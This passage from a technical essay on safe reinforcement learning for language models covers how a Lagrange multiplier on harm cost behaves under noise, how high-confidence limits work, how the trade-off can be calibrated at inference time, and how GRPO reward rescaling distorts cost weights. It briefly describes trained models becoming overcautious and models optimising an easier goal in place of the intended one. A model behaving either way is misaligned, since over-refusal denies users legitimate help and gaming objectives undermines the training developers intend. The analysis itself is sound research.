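Random error also affects the multiplier. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a model that is not changing, the exact multiplier is zero when average cost is below the limit and the maximum allowed value when it is above. Suppose the maximum is 10 and a model's true average cost is 0.01 below the limit. If the estimate of that cost has a standard error of 0.02, there is a 31% chance that it is above the limit and the multiplier jumps from 0 to 10.

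Real training programs change λ in small steps, which avoids the jump but can still make the model swing slowly between causing too much harm and being overcautious. The multiplier λ keeps rising as long as measured harm is above the limit, even when the penalty is already large enough to bring the harm down. By the time measured harm reaches the limit, λ is too high and the model becomes overcautious. λ then falls until the harm returns.

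A simple way to smooth the response is to make λ proportional to the excess, with λ = β × (average cost − limit) above the limit and λ = 0 otherwise. With β = 10, an excess of 0.01 gives a λ of 0.1, and an excess of 0.1 a λ of 1. But the penalty then continues only while average cost is above the limit, so if it takes a λ of 1 to restrain the model, average cost settles 0.1 too high.

Yu, Song and colleagues add a second signal, the average cost of the runs that score best after the penalty. Between zero and the ceiling, their multiplier satisfies

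λ = β × (average cost + cost of the best-scoring runs − limit).

The penalty weight λ can start to rise before the model exceeds the limit. If the best-scoring runs have the same cost as the average run, the penalty begins once average cost passes half the limit. The paper also proves that λ never changes by more than β times the change in the two costs combined, which limits how far noise can move it.

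In tests on simulated robots and video games, the method earned more reward than a human baseline in 6 of 18 game settings while keeping average cost within the limit. Costs in these tasks start at zero, unlike the cost scores in Safe RLHF. With a limit of −3, the formula would apply no penalty until average cost reached about −1.5, well past the limit, so a developer would have to shift the scores before using it.

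### Allowing for chance in the safety test

A model can stay within a harm limit on the prompts used to test it but exceed that limit on others. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* observes that Safe RLHF does not guarantee how likely a trained model is to meet its limit. The paper replaces the limit on average harm with one that must hold with high probability.

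Suppose cost scores have a standard deviation of 2 and the developer tests 400 answers to new prompts. To be 95% confident that the true average is below 0, the developer needs a measured average below about −0.16. With 10,000 answers, an average below about −0.03 is enough. This margin accounts for sampling error but not for the cost model's own errors.

### Changing the trade-off after training

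Adjusting λ during training ties the finished model to one limit on harm. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) leave the language model unchanged and use r − λc to choose among its answers. In their ideal rule, an answer's new probability is proportional to its original probability times the exponential of (r − λc)/β, where the constant β sets how closely to follow the original model.

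Take the detailed and cautious answers from the beginning of this section, and suppose the original model writes each half the time. With the constant set to 1, the rule gives:

| λ | Chance of the detailed answer | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 0.46 |
| 1 | 27% | −0.46 |
| 2 | 5% | −0.91 |

Average cost never rises as λ increases, so a computer can find the right λ by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. For a limit of −0.5, it would find a λ of about 1.05. Chittepu and colleagues run this search on a small set of prompts, with several sampled answers to each. A developer can later change the limit by repeating the search, without retraining the language model. If the prompts in the set don't resemble the ones users send, the λ will be wrong for users' prompts.

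Chittepu and colleagues report a better balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. Best-of-N sampling outperformed the other methods that leave the model unchanged and performed nearly as well as methods that retrain it.

They treat the calibrated λ as exact for methods that score whole answers, including best-of-N sampling, but the match can be poor. At λ = 1.05, the cautious answer scores 2.05 and the detailed one 0.95, so best-of-10 sampling returns the cautious answer unless all ten samples are detailed, which happens about once in 1,000 times. The average cost is then almost −1 instead of −0.5. Real answers vary more continuously, which should make the gap smaller, but developers who use best-of-N should still measure the average cost of the answers it returns.

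### Dividing each reward by its spread

Even a carefully chosen λ can have a different effect than intended when the training program rescales the scores. Many developers now train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to each prompt, and the program subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive results more likely.

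If the program adds several rewards together before this step, the reward that varies most has the most influence. *MO-GRPO* (2025) identifies this bias and corrects it by rescaling each reward according to its variance. *Two is better than one* (2026) trains models on two rewards unrelated to harm. Adding them together before this step let one outweigh the other in the training signal by roughly ten to one.

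Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, rescale each reward separately, then apply the weights and add the results. With a helpfulness reward and a cost, each answer's score becomes

(r − average r)/σr − λ × (c − average c)/σc,

where σr and σc are the standard deviations of the two scores within the group. Multiplying through by σr shows that the effective weight on cost is λσr/σc. If noise in the cost model doubles σc, the effective weight halves, although nobody has changed λ.

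In the next table, λ is 3, and the rewards and true costs each have a standard deviation of 1. The last column shows λ multiplied by the reliability of the cost scores, as in the breeders' indices.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Spread of measured costs | Effective weight after rescaling | λ × reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 1.7 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
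| 3 | 3.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Rescaling therefore moves the weight in the right direction for ranking a single group of answers, but not far enough. But training uses many groups, and if the errors average out over them, the weight should stay at 3 and halving it is a mistake.

Rescaling within each group also removes information about severity. Suppose one of eight answers has a harm score of 1 and the rest have a score of 0. After rescaling, the harmful answer is about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and it would be in the same place if its original score were 100. On a harmless prompt, where the scores differ only by tiny errors, rescaling makes those errors as large as the real differences on a dangerous prompt, so training penalises some harmless answers.

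According to *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026), rescaling each reward is still a hidden way of weighting them. Some developers keep λ's original meaning by not dividing by the standard deviation. When Liu and colleagues tried this on a task where models call software tools, the models learned to make correct calls but not to use the required format. A developer could instead divide by a fixed number, measured once on reliable data. An adjustable multiplier would also restore the average weight, because it would rise until the model met the limit on unscaled cost. However, it could not restore the lost differences in severity.

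Liu and colleagues found that changing the weights sometimes had little effect because models optimised for the easier goal, like the model that learned to give brief guesses. They too credit the easier goal only in answers that do well enough on the harder one. A developer could similarly reward helpfulness only in answers that a cost model passes, but the cost model would need to be good at recognising safe answers. Based on Pandit and colleagues' measurements, the Safe RLHF cost model would deny credit to nine out of ten safe answers.
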